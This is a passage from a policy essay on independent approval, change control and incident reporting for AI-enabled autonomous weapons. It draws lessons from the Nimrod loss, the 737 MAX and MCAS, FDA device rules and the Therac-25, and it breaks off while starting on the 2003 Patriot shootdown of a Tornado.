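An emergency route is reasonable, and medicine has one too. But the White House has set stricter conditions for a less dangerous kind of exception. Under its June 2026 memorandum, an agency needs a waiver to keep a contract with a company that repeatedly defies its AI policy. The waiver can last no more than a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Applying the same two conditions to weapons would take little extra work.

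The number of completed reviews is unknown. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that by 2023 officials were declining to answer questions about the reviews. One said that the new process had started but that the details were classified.

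The innocent explanation for the 2019 answer is that the department had built nothing that needed a review. The answer also means the process went untested for its first six years. The best evidence that a regulator can refuse approval is that it has done so, as the FDA did twice with AcroMed's spinal screws. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviews, rejects, exempts and waives each year without naming any of them.

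### Lawyers and testers

Every weapon also needs a legal review, including those exempt from the panel. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has conducted legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s. For an autonomous weapon that goes to the panel, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

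The lawyers who review a weapon ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. They can find it unlawful, and the law of war gives them a standard from outside the department. But they work for the government that wants the weapon, and no international body checks their answers. They also review the weapon's expected use in general, so a favourable opinion doesn't settle whether any particular attack is lawful. For a weapon that uses AI, the opinion can't be more reliable than the test results the lawyers had.

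Those results come mainly from the armed services, whose testing the director of operational test and evaluation oversees. The director is probably the most independent person in the process, because the Senate confirms the appointment and the director's reports go to Congress as well as to the secretary. The director can't veto a weapon, but officials would find a bad report awkward to ignore.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut removed people who check the trials, which the services' own test agencies still run.

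The Pentagon's test oversight office existed to check other people's tests. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. The remaining officers each handle more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they don't know well. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the department had also abolished the office's deputy director posts and created a technical director and a section for space and strategic warfare. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

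Newer weapons often bypass the office anyway. For fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. By February 2026 its oversight list had only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An autonomous weapon among the other 95 or so must still go through the tests in Section 3, but the service that wants the weapon runs them without the office's oversight.

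In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered a new post in the department to manage the portfolio of unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Its holder answers directly to senior leadership, which may well speed up decisions. But a person in charge of delivering these systems can't also be the independent check on them.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's defence bill would instead write the senior review into law, so that no later secretary could drop it by reissuing the directive.

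### What Britain did after Nimrod

An armed force can create a regulator with the power to refuse it approval. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a bay with no fire protection. All 14 people on board died.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. BAE Systems prepared it between 2002 and 2005 for the ministry team that managed the fleet, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in his October 2009 report that the safety case had been a paperwork exercise. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they looked for documents that confirmed this.

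According to Haddon-Cave, BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed the work over, and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports it was supposed to assess. Haddon-Cave thought competent work would have revealed the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

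XV230's safety case had apparently gone through every step that a good process requires. There was a hazard log, a contractor, a customer and an independent adviser. Someone who asked only whether the safety case had been independently reviewed would have been told that it had. It is safer to ask the reviewers for an example of something they sent back.

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which had weakened the people responsible for airworthiness. He recommended a separate regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work in April 2010 and has been part of the Defence Safety Authority since 2015. The MAA writes binding rules for military flying, certifies new types of aircraft, and approves and audits the organisations that design and maintain them. It can suspend or withdraw those approvals. A unit that can't meet a rule has to ask the MAA for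 a waiver, whereas at the Pentagon the reviewers ask a superior to waive their own review.

The MAA remains inside the Ministry of Defence. Many of its staff are officers who may later return to the service they regulated, and they all ultimately answer to the defence secretary, so the MAA is less independent than a civil authority. But it is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them, a separation that Nimrod had lacked.

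### Whether the MAA covers targeting software

The MAA regulates air safety, so its rules are relevant to targeting software that could disturb the flight controls or release a bomb unexpectedly. The rules set no standard for recognising targets, and the Airbus engineers' drone example has the same gap.

The ministry addresses some of this in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a mandatory internal policy it published in November 2024. JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, from planning through testing and use to disposal. It therefore covers decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Teams must assess their systems' ethical and safety risks and refer the more serious ones to senior levels. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for its compliance.

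Naming one accountable officer improves on a process in which many people contribute but no one makes the decision. But that officer belongs to the organisation that is buying or using the AI, much as the Nimrod team belonged to the organisation that needed the aircraft. JSP 936 does not create a body like the MAA that could refuse to certify a targeting system. The ministry's ethics panel has outside members, but it only advises.

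People can easily fail to follow internal guidance when no outside body enforces it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes a report by congressional auditors on American weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials acknowledged that this work did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition and a system to defeat camouflage.

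Britain could extend the MAA's model to such software. The main obstacle is the lack of technical standards. In 2010 the MAA could draw on decades of civil and military airworthiness standards, but a regulator for target recognition would start with almost none. This is a reason to begin with a few systems, and perhaps to let the regulator write the first standards as it examines them, as the FDA did with its special controls for IDx-DR. But the lack of standards doesn't justify leaving the approval decision with the buyer in the meantime.

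### Someone to act for the people near the target

Passengers and patients do not sit on approval panels either, but they can influence regulators by voting, suing, or refusing to fly or have an operation. Relatives of the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes campaigned for the 2020 act, and the families of the Nimrod crew pressed for answers through the inquest and the courts. Both reforms came about partly because the people who bore the risk, or their relatives, could put pressure on those who had approved it.

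Civilians who live near a military target usually have none of these powers. They belong to another country, they don't learn that the weapon exists until somebody uses it, and foreign courts rarely hear their claims. The ethical principles behind JSP 936 call for the British defence ministry to consider everyone AI affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, but none of those people has a representative with a vote on the system.

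Host governments can sometimes act for civilians. In June 2026, Gallego asked Hegseth what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department had briefed its allies on the weapons (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). An ally has reason to protect its own citizens, and it can make the tests a condition of letting the weapon in. This helps people near American bases, but not people in a country the United States is attacking.

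An office inside the defence ministry could do more, but a representative whose post depends on the secretary is in the same weak position as the test office. Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022 to help American forces learn how to reduce civilian harm, but in March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close it.

Medical research offers a better model, because doctors sometimes have to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients who can't consent. Under FDA rules, the researchers must first consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and tell the public about the plans and risks. An ethics committee with at least one member from outside the institution then has to approve the trial. Hospital managers can block a trial the committee has approved, but they can't go ahead with one it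 has refused.

A weapons panel could include a member with a similar role, who would examine only the risk to people who are not targets. That member would need a security clearance and a fixed term, and should not depend on the armed services for their next job. Before testing began, the member could insist that the tests include buses, ambulances and people fleeing, and could ask for the error rate on each. If the other reviewers approved the weapon over the member's written objection, they would have to answer it in writing and send both documents to the legislature's defence committees.

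The member would be checking that governments had weighed harm to foreigners, which they have already accepted a legal duty to do. This responds to the obvious objection that defence officials serve their own citizens and that nobody elected the member to speak for foreigners. A harder problem is that the member can't consult the people concerned without revealing the weapon, and may know little about how they live. Aid workers and former residents of recent war zones could help by describing, without seeing the weapon, what ordinary traffic looks like on a road out of a city under attack.

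## Controlling changes after approval

A weapons panel examines one version of a weapon. The maker then fixes faults, adds features and retrains the software, and after enough changes the troops have a product that the panel never saw. Whether the old test results still apply depends on what changed, so someone has to check each time.

An approval can go out of date even if the product stays the same. Early in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was reportedly listed as a military facility in outdated data. A targeting system with no fault in its code can make the same mistake if a building's use has changed since the data was collected.

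### What counts as a major change

Federal aviation regulation 21.93 classifies changes to a type design as minor or major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. The applicant must show the FAA that the aircraft still meets the rules after a major change, but a company can make minor changes using an approval method the FAA has already accepted, without sending in the evidence first.

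The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is minor or major. Altering one number in the flight-control software may be major, even though replacing every reading light in the cabin may be minor. The company usually makes the first classification, and calling a change minor saves it time.

Regulation 21.101 determines which edition of the safety rules a changed aircraft must meet. Normally the changed parts, and everything the change affects, must meet the rules in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker may use older rules for areas the change doesn't affect, for a change the FAA finds not significant, or where meeting the new rule would be impractical or do little for safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the earlier certification. The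 maker needs a new type certificate if the redesign is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine nearly everything again.

Regulators have good reasons to let makers adapt an old design. A wing that has flown safely for decades comes with better evidence of safety than a new one, and pilots who already know the aircraft need less retraining. Boeing has used this route for the 737 since the FAA certified the first model in 1967. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Boeing had persuaded the FAA that meeting the newest rule on crew alerts would be impractical, so the MAX kept an older arrangement of warning lights.

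### Following one change through flight software

DO-178C requires a similar analysis for software. The thrust-reverser program described earlier treats a landing-gear leg as compressed after three sensor readings in a row. If the sensors flicker on rough runways, a programmer might raise the number to five, an edit that takes seconds. Because the readings are 20 milliseconds apart, the change would delay the reversers by 40 milliseconds, during which an aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels 2.8 metres.

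Before releasing the new version, the team does a change impact analysis. The engineers follow the links from the altered requirement to the code and tests that depend on it. They check timing, memory and data passed to other programs, and consider whether the crew would notice any difference. They repeat the tests the change affects, and run others to confirm that nothing else broke. They also have to ask the safety engineers whether 2.8 metres matters to any calculation of stopping distance. This step is the easiest to neglect, because the safety assessment may be years old and belong to another team.

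### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles the engine casings produced lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Federal rules require roughly the opposite. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

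At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring more certification and training work. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system.

Boeing first designed the system for unusual high-speed turns. In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX needed similar help at low speed, so Boeing expanded the system.

| | Earlier design | Design in service |
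|---|---|---|
| Where it was meant to act | High-speed turns | High-speed turns and slow flight near a stall |
| Trigger | Steep angle to the airflow and high g-force | Steep angle to the airflow |
| Largest tail movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees, at low speed |
| Airflow-angle sensors it read on a given flight | One | One |

The tail has to move further in slow air to have the same effect, so the larger figure was less reckless than it looks. Removing the g-force trigger was at least as important, because a false reading from the angle sensor could then activate MCAS by itself, whereas the earlier design also required an unusual reading from a second kind of sensor. The aircraft had two angle sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one on each flight. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the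 failure of a single sensor.

Whenever the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, which allowed the design to depend on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The simulator tests behind the rating moved the tail without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. On a real flight, that sensor would also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column.

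The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that detailed the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they were unaware of it.

In late March 2016, while Boeing was expanding MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA's training officials to let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA then required only a short computer course for pilots moving from the previous 737. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots had to train in a simulator.

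In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, Forkner. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS. If his lawyers were right, change control failed inside Boeing before it failed at the FAA.

The delivered aircraft departed from their approved design in another way. Every MAX should have warned its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The supplier's software tied the warning to an optional display, so it worked on only about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

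### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft by switching off the electric trim, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination.

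On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, and Boeing began to redesign the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying even after estimating in December that, without a software fix, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly.

Waiting may have seemed tolerable because the average risk over a few months was low. About 350 of these aircraft were in service at the time. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the estimate implied only a 1% or 2% chance of another crash in the next five months. But the estimate, like Boeing's earlier one, depended on a guess about pilots.

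Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the electric trim as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the air pressure on the tail. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's failure to reduce engine power.

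The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and Europe followed on the 12th. The FAA grounded the plane on the 13th and did not lift the order until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

### Whose failure it was

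In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had not updated some of those documents as the design changed. The team criticised the changed product rule for letting regulators examine changes one by one, and wanted regulators to consider the effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

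The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee was harsher in its September 2020 report, blaming production pressure, mistaken assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The majority also found it telling that both Boeing and the FAA considered the MAX compliant with the rules.

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed in part. In January 2020 it found the certification system generally effective, and doubted that treating the MAX as an all-new aircraft would have led to closer scrutiny. This is plausible, since FAA engineers still would not have known about a change that Boeing left out of its documents. But Boeing could not have described MCAS on an all-new aircraft as a small addition to something familiar. In December 2020 Congress addressed the information gap with an act that requires makers of airliners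 to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew, and to report later changes that affect what they told it.

Boeing and the FAA had each judged some version of MCAS before passengers flew. The judgments went wrong because the assumption about how pilots would react, the sensor design and the manual were all based on a version that had since changed. An assessor of a weapon should therefore ask what assumptions its approval relied on, especially about operators, and which software version each assumption was last checked against.

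### When a device maker has to go back to the FDA

The maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and for any major change to the intended use. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software, the maker can usually go ahead without a new submission if the change only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification. Otherwise, a new submission is needed if the change creates or alters a possible cause of serious harm, requires a new or different safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

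The maker must compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, so it has to assess a series of small changes by their combined effect. It must keep a written justification for any change it doesn't submit. The weakness is that the maker decides for itself whether a change needs review, and the FDA may see its reasoning only during an inspection.

This test works badly for software that learns from examples. Retraining is meant to affect clinical performance, so under a strict reading nearly every retrained version would have to go back to the FDA. Companies would then have a reason to leave a mediocre model in hospitals for years.

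### Approving changes before they happen

The maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can release the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. The FDA accepted an early plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart. Congress gave the practice a clear legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under both versions, a plan should contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

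The program mentioned at the start, which flags suspected bleeding in adults' head scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, could have such a plan. The plan's description of modifications might allow the maker to retrain the existing network on new scans from adults and to add scanners from one named manufacturer.

The protocol sets out where the new scans come from, how three radiologists label them, and how the maker ensures that no patient's scans appear in both the training set and the test set. The test set has 400 scans with bleeding and 600 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. To pass, a new version's sensitivity must have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 90%. A version that finds 376 of the 400 bleeds scores 94%, with an interval from about 91% to 96%, and passes. One that finds 370 scores 92.5%, but its interval starts at about 89%, so it fails. Separate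 pass marks cover false alarms, small bleeds and each make of scanner.

The protocol also has to limit how many attempts the maker gets. Suppose the maker tries 20 versions whose true sensitivity is exactly 90%. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The plan might therefore allow two attempts before the maker must collect new test scans.

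Finally, the protocol covers the release. A few hospitals get the new version first, users learn what changed, and the maker can restore the old version quickly.

The impact assessment covers each modification separately and then both together. For example, training the network to catch smaller bleeds may produce more false alarms, which push other urgent patients down the radiologist's list.

| Proposed change | What the maker must do |
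|---|---|
| Retrain on new scans from adults | Release it if it passes every test in the plan |
| Add the named manufacturer's scanners | The same |
| Add scanners from a different manufacturer | Apply the ordinary test, and probably make a new submission |
| Flag bleeding in infants | Make a new submission |
| Tell doctors that a scan needs no radiologist | Make a new submission for a new intended use |
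| Repair a security flaw with no other effect | Record the reason and release it |

Section 515C also prevents one kind of drift between products. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance may compare its device only with the version the FDA cleared, not with a later version that the first maker changed under its plan.

The FDA reviews the plan rather than each new version, so it has to trust the company to run the tests honestly. A company that departs from the plan risks selling a device it has no authority to sell. Little public evidence exists yet on how well devices perform after such updates. But the plan is an unusually explicit record of judgment made in advance, because it states which future versions the approval covers. A plan like this for MCAS, with a limit of 0.6 degrees, would have required a new review of the 2.5-degree version.

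### Who decides what is substantial

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a modified autonomous weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. The list sensibly includes enemy countermeasures, which aviation and medical device regulators have little reason to consider. But the clause covers only modified weapons. If the enemy changes its methods and the weapon stays the same, the directive relies on a separate duty to monitor whether the system needs more testing.

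The difference must also be large enough to "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". That scope depends on how the reviewers worded their approval, so an assessor needs to see the wording as well as confirm that approval was given. If the reviewers approved a seeker for three named models of missile launcher in open desert, adding a fourth model plainly falls outside the scope, but it probably doesn't if they approved the seeker for "air-defence equipment".

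The directive doesn't name anyone to decide whether a difference is substantial. The armed services must submit the weapons that need approval, so in practice the service that owns the weapon decides first and can ask the working group for advice. The service doesn't have to record a decision that a modification is too small to need review, although exemptions must be recorded. A medical device maker that makes the same kind of decision has to write down its reasons.

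Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. A fixed list of substantial changes would quickly become outdated, but even if the definition is left open, someone should be responsible for deciding whether a change is substantial.

After the first operational test, any further change, even a small one, requires appropriate checks that it has not degraded critical safety features. The director of operational test can require more testing when a change adds or alters an "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These triggers suit conventional software well. But retraining an image classifier can leave the states and transitions unchanged and still cause it to start mistaking ambulances for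 launchers. Someone has to notice that what the system counts as a target has changed. The directive's legal reviews also cover modifications, so lawyers have a chance to ask about such changes.

The draft text from the UN's GGE on LAWS has a more useful test. States would review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This test is based on what the weapon does, so it would cover the retrained classifier. Under the draft, the system also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during a mission. But the review covers only compliance with humanitarian law, and this draft too leaves "significant" undefined.

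### Weekly updates

Suppose a contractor retrains a target classifier every week, and each new version changes the answers on 0.5% of a fixed set of test images. The service reviews updates that make a substantial difference, which it has set at 5%. No update will ever trigger a review if staff compare each version only with the previous one. If each update changes the answers on images that earlier updates didn't affect, the difference from the approved version will reach 5% after ten weeks and 26% after a year.

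The directive requires the second comparison, so weekly updates could trigger a review. That depends on somebody keeping the approved version, running both versions on the same images and having the authority to stop the next release, and the directive doesn't require any such routine. Counting the answers that changed also isn't enough, because a version that differs from the approved one on 4% of the images is probably safer if every difference corrects a mistake, while one that differs only on a single kind of bus may be much worse.

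Pentagon policy encourages frequent software updates. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, covers software from embedded systems to commercial subscriptions. Its principles call for treating software as "never done", testing it continuously rather than at "final gates", and delegating decisions to "the lowest practical level".

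There is a sound case for this, because testing every code change finds mistakes while they are easy to correct, and a known security flaw in a weapon should be fixed without waiting for a committee. The instruction also doesn't cancel Directive 3000.09, and it keeps more checks than its slogans suggest. It requires operational evaluation in realistic conditions, periodic government cyber tests that are independent of the developers, and machine-readable evidence of what each program contains.

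Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. For each AI capability, they must verify before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, then monitor them during use. An FDA plan includes several of the same elements. However, the requirement for human approval depends on whether AI wrote the change, and a human engineer retraining a classifier by hand could alter its targets much more than an AI-written patch would.

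Continuous testing is also unreliable for changes that nobody thought to test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file, of a kind that it updated often and released without the staged rollout it used for new code. The file passed an automated check but crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights. A new set of weights for a target classifier is also a data file, so it could be released without a staged rollout in the same way.

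The change that matters may not be in the weapon. Tan points out that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems, where AI agents combine incoming data and propose courses of action. If the planning software starts sending a missile different targets, a review of the missile alone will not detect the change. The CSIS proposal to treat the whole chain as a weapon system would help catch such changes, though it would also make far more updates subject to review.

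The same difficulty affects the purchasing rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Pentagon's route for buying software because AI products depend on changing data and models as well as on code.

### A change plan for a weapon

A predetermined plan could suit some of these updates, and the Pentagon could probably use one without rewriting the directive. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside what the reviewers approved, so the reviewers could approve a list of permitted changes along with the original weapon.

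Such a plan would suit the radar-hunting weapon discussed earlier. Armed forces already update their aircraft's libraries of radar signals, often quickly, because enemies buy new radars and alter old ones. A plan might let engineers add the signal of another air-defence radar of an approved kind. It would not let them add communications equipment, extend the search time, or send the weapon to a region with different civilian radars.

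Each new library would be tested against 3,000 varied recordings of civilian transmitters and would have to match none of them. By the formula given earlier, the rate of false matches for a library that passed would probably be below one in 1,000. The plan would limit the number of attempts at the test and require new recordings at intervals. An official outside the programme would hold the recordings and sign each release, and could refuse to sign. Every version would be compared with the approved one, and the senior reviewers would receive a list of the changes every quarter.

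An image classifier that identifies vehicles is less suited to such a plan, because an army often can't find out what it hit. A hospital usually learns within hours or days whether a patient was bleeding, so the maker of the head-scan program can label new examples reliably. If engineers retrain the vehicle classifier on its own past attacks and assume that those targets were launchers, they train it to repeat its mistakes with more confidence. The plan should therefore allow retraining only on examples that somebody has confirmed independently. Some campaigns may produce too few of these for monthly retraining, let alone weekly.

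If an enemy changes its signals on Monday, commanders may lose aircraft on Tuesday, so they won't wait for a quarterly meeting to approve an update. The plan moves the slow part, deciding which changes are acceptable and how to test them, to the months before the war. Running a new library against 3,000 recordings takes a computer very little time.

A plan is least helpful when the enemy does something its drafters did not foresee. If an enemy air force starts disguising its radars by imitating weather radar signals, the seeker can't both find those radars and pass the test on civilian transmitters. Engineers under pressure will want to relax the pass mark. The plan should prevent them from doing so themselves and require the weapon to go back to the senior reviewers, who may have to forbid its use wherever there are weather radars.

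## Reporting incidents and withdrawing approval

If an enemy starts disguising its radars as weather radars, somebody has to notice before anyone can send the weapon back to the senior reviewers. The same applies to a mistake the reviewers made at the start. Civil regulators expect some of their approvals to be wrong, so they require people to report failures, they have someone find the cause, and they keep the power to change or stop every copy of the product.

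### Twenty-four hours to tell the FAA

Federal aviation regulation 21.3 lists thirteen kinds of occurrence, including engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, and flight-control malfunctions that interfere with normal control. If a manufacturer determines that a defect in its product has caused one of these, it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. If the faulty part has already left the factory, the manufacturer must also report a defect that could cause one. The 24 hours start only when the company makes its determination, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report.

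Crews can report incidents confidentially through a separate system, which grew out of an accident. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while descending toward Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

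NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA's staff remove names before sharing the reports. The FAA pays for the system and generally won't fine or suspend people for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days. That protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because people choose whether to report, the reports help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are.

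The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has been fully independent of the FAA and the Department of Transportation since 1975. This independence matters because an investigator who worked for the FAA might have to conclude that a colleague should never have approved the aircraft. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA has to respond. Courts can't admit the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which helps separate finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays for it.

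The FAA acts through airworthiness directives, binding rules that it issues when an unsafe condition probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, before investigators had found the cause, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same panel until their operators had inspected them. Investigators later found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the panel in place. The FAA isn't always so quick, and it let the MAX keep flying during the five months between the two earlier crashes.

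### Six overdoses from one machine

Hospitals learned the value of shared reports from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

When staff in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL whether the machine could have injured a patient there, the company replied in February 1986 that it could not have, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then, a patient in Georgia had sued over her injuries and AECL had investigated an overdose in Ontario. After a patient in Tyler, Texas, was burned that March, AECL's engineers told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later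 the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that editing the treatment settings quickly could trigger the fault.

Each hospital had seen only one or two strange injuries, which it could attribute to bad luck or an electrical fault. Only AECL could compare injuries across hospitals, and it also had the most to lose. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such injuries to the FDA. The last overdose, again in Yakima, happened after AECL had started correcting the first software error, and was caused by a different one.

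### Deadlines for devices, and the reports that never arrive

Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990. The main deadlines are now in part 803 of the FDA's regulations.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury its device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
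| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death the device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury the device may have caused | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The duty to report malfunctions matters because it covers cases in which nobody was hurt. But it applies only to companies. Doctors' offices, where IDx intended its eye test to be used, don't have to report anything.

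The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. If a device needs correcting, its maker usually starts the recall itself. The maker generally has to notify the FDA within ten working days if the recall is meant to reduce a health risk. The FDA can order a recall if the maker refuses, and it can withdraw a premarket approval.

Many failures never reach the database. In 1986 GAO found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. That was before hospitals had a duty to report, but later evidence also shows problems. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise incidents in a separate system that the public could not see. Christina Jewett, a journalist at Kaiser Health News, revealed its scale in March 2019. The FDA ended the programme and released more than five million reports. In 2025 Alexander Everhart and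 colleagues examined over four million manufacturer reports in the *BMJ* and found that only about 71% arrived on time. Roughly 14% were late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates.

The recall rates for AI devices given earlier therefore probably miss some faults. The FDA also warns against using MAUDE to calculate failure rates. A device with 200 reports may be more dangerous than one with 50, or it may have ten times as many users.

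### Two aircraft in ten days

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each shot or set the system to fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

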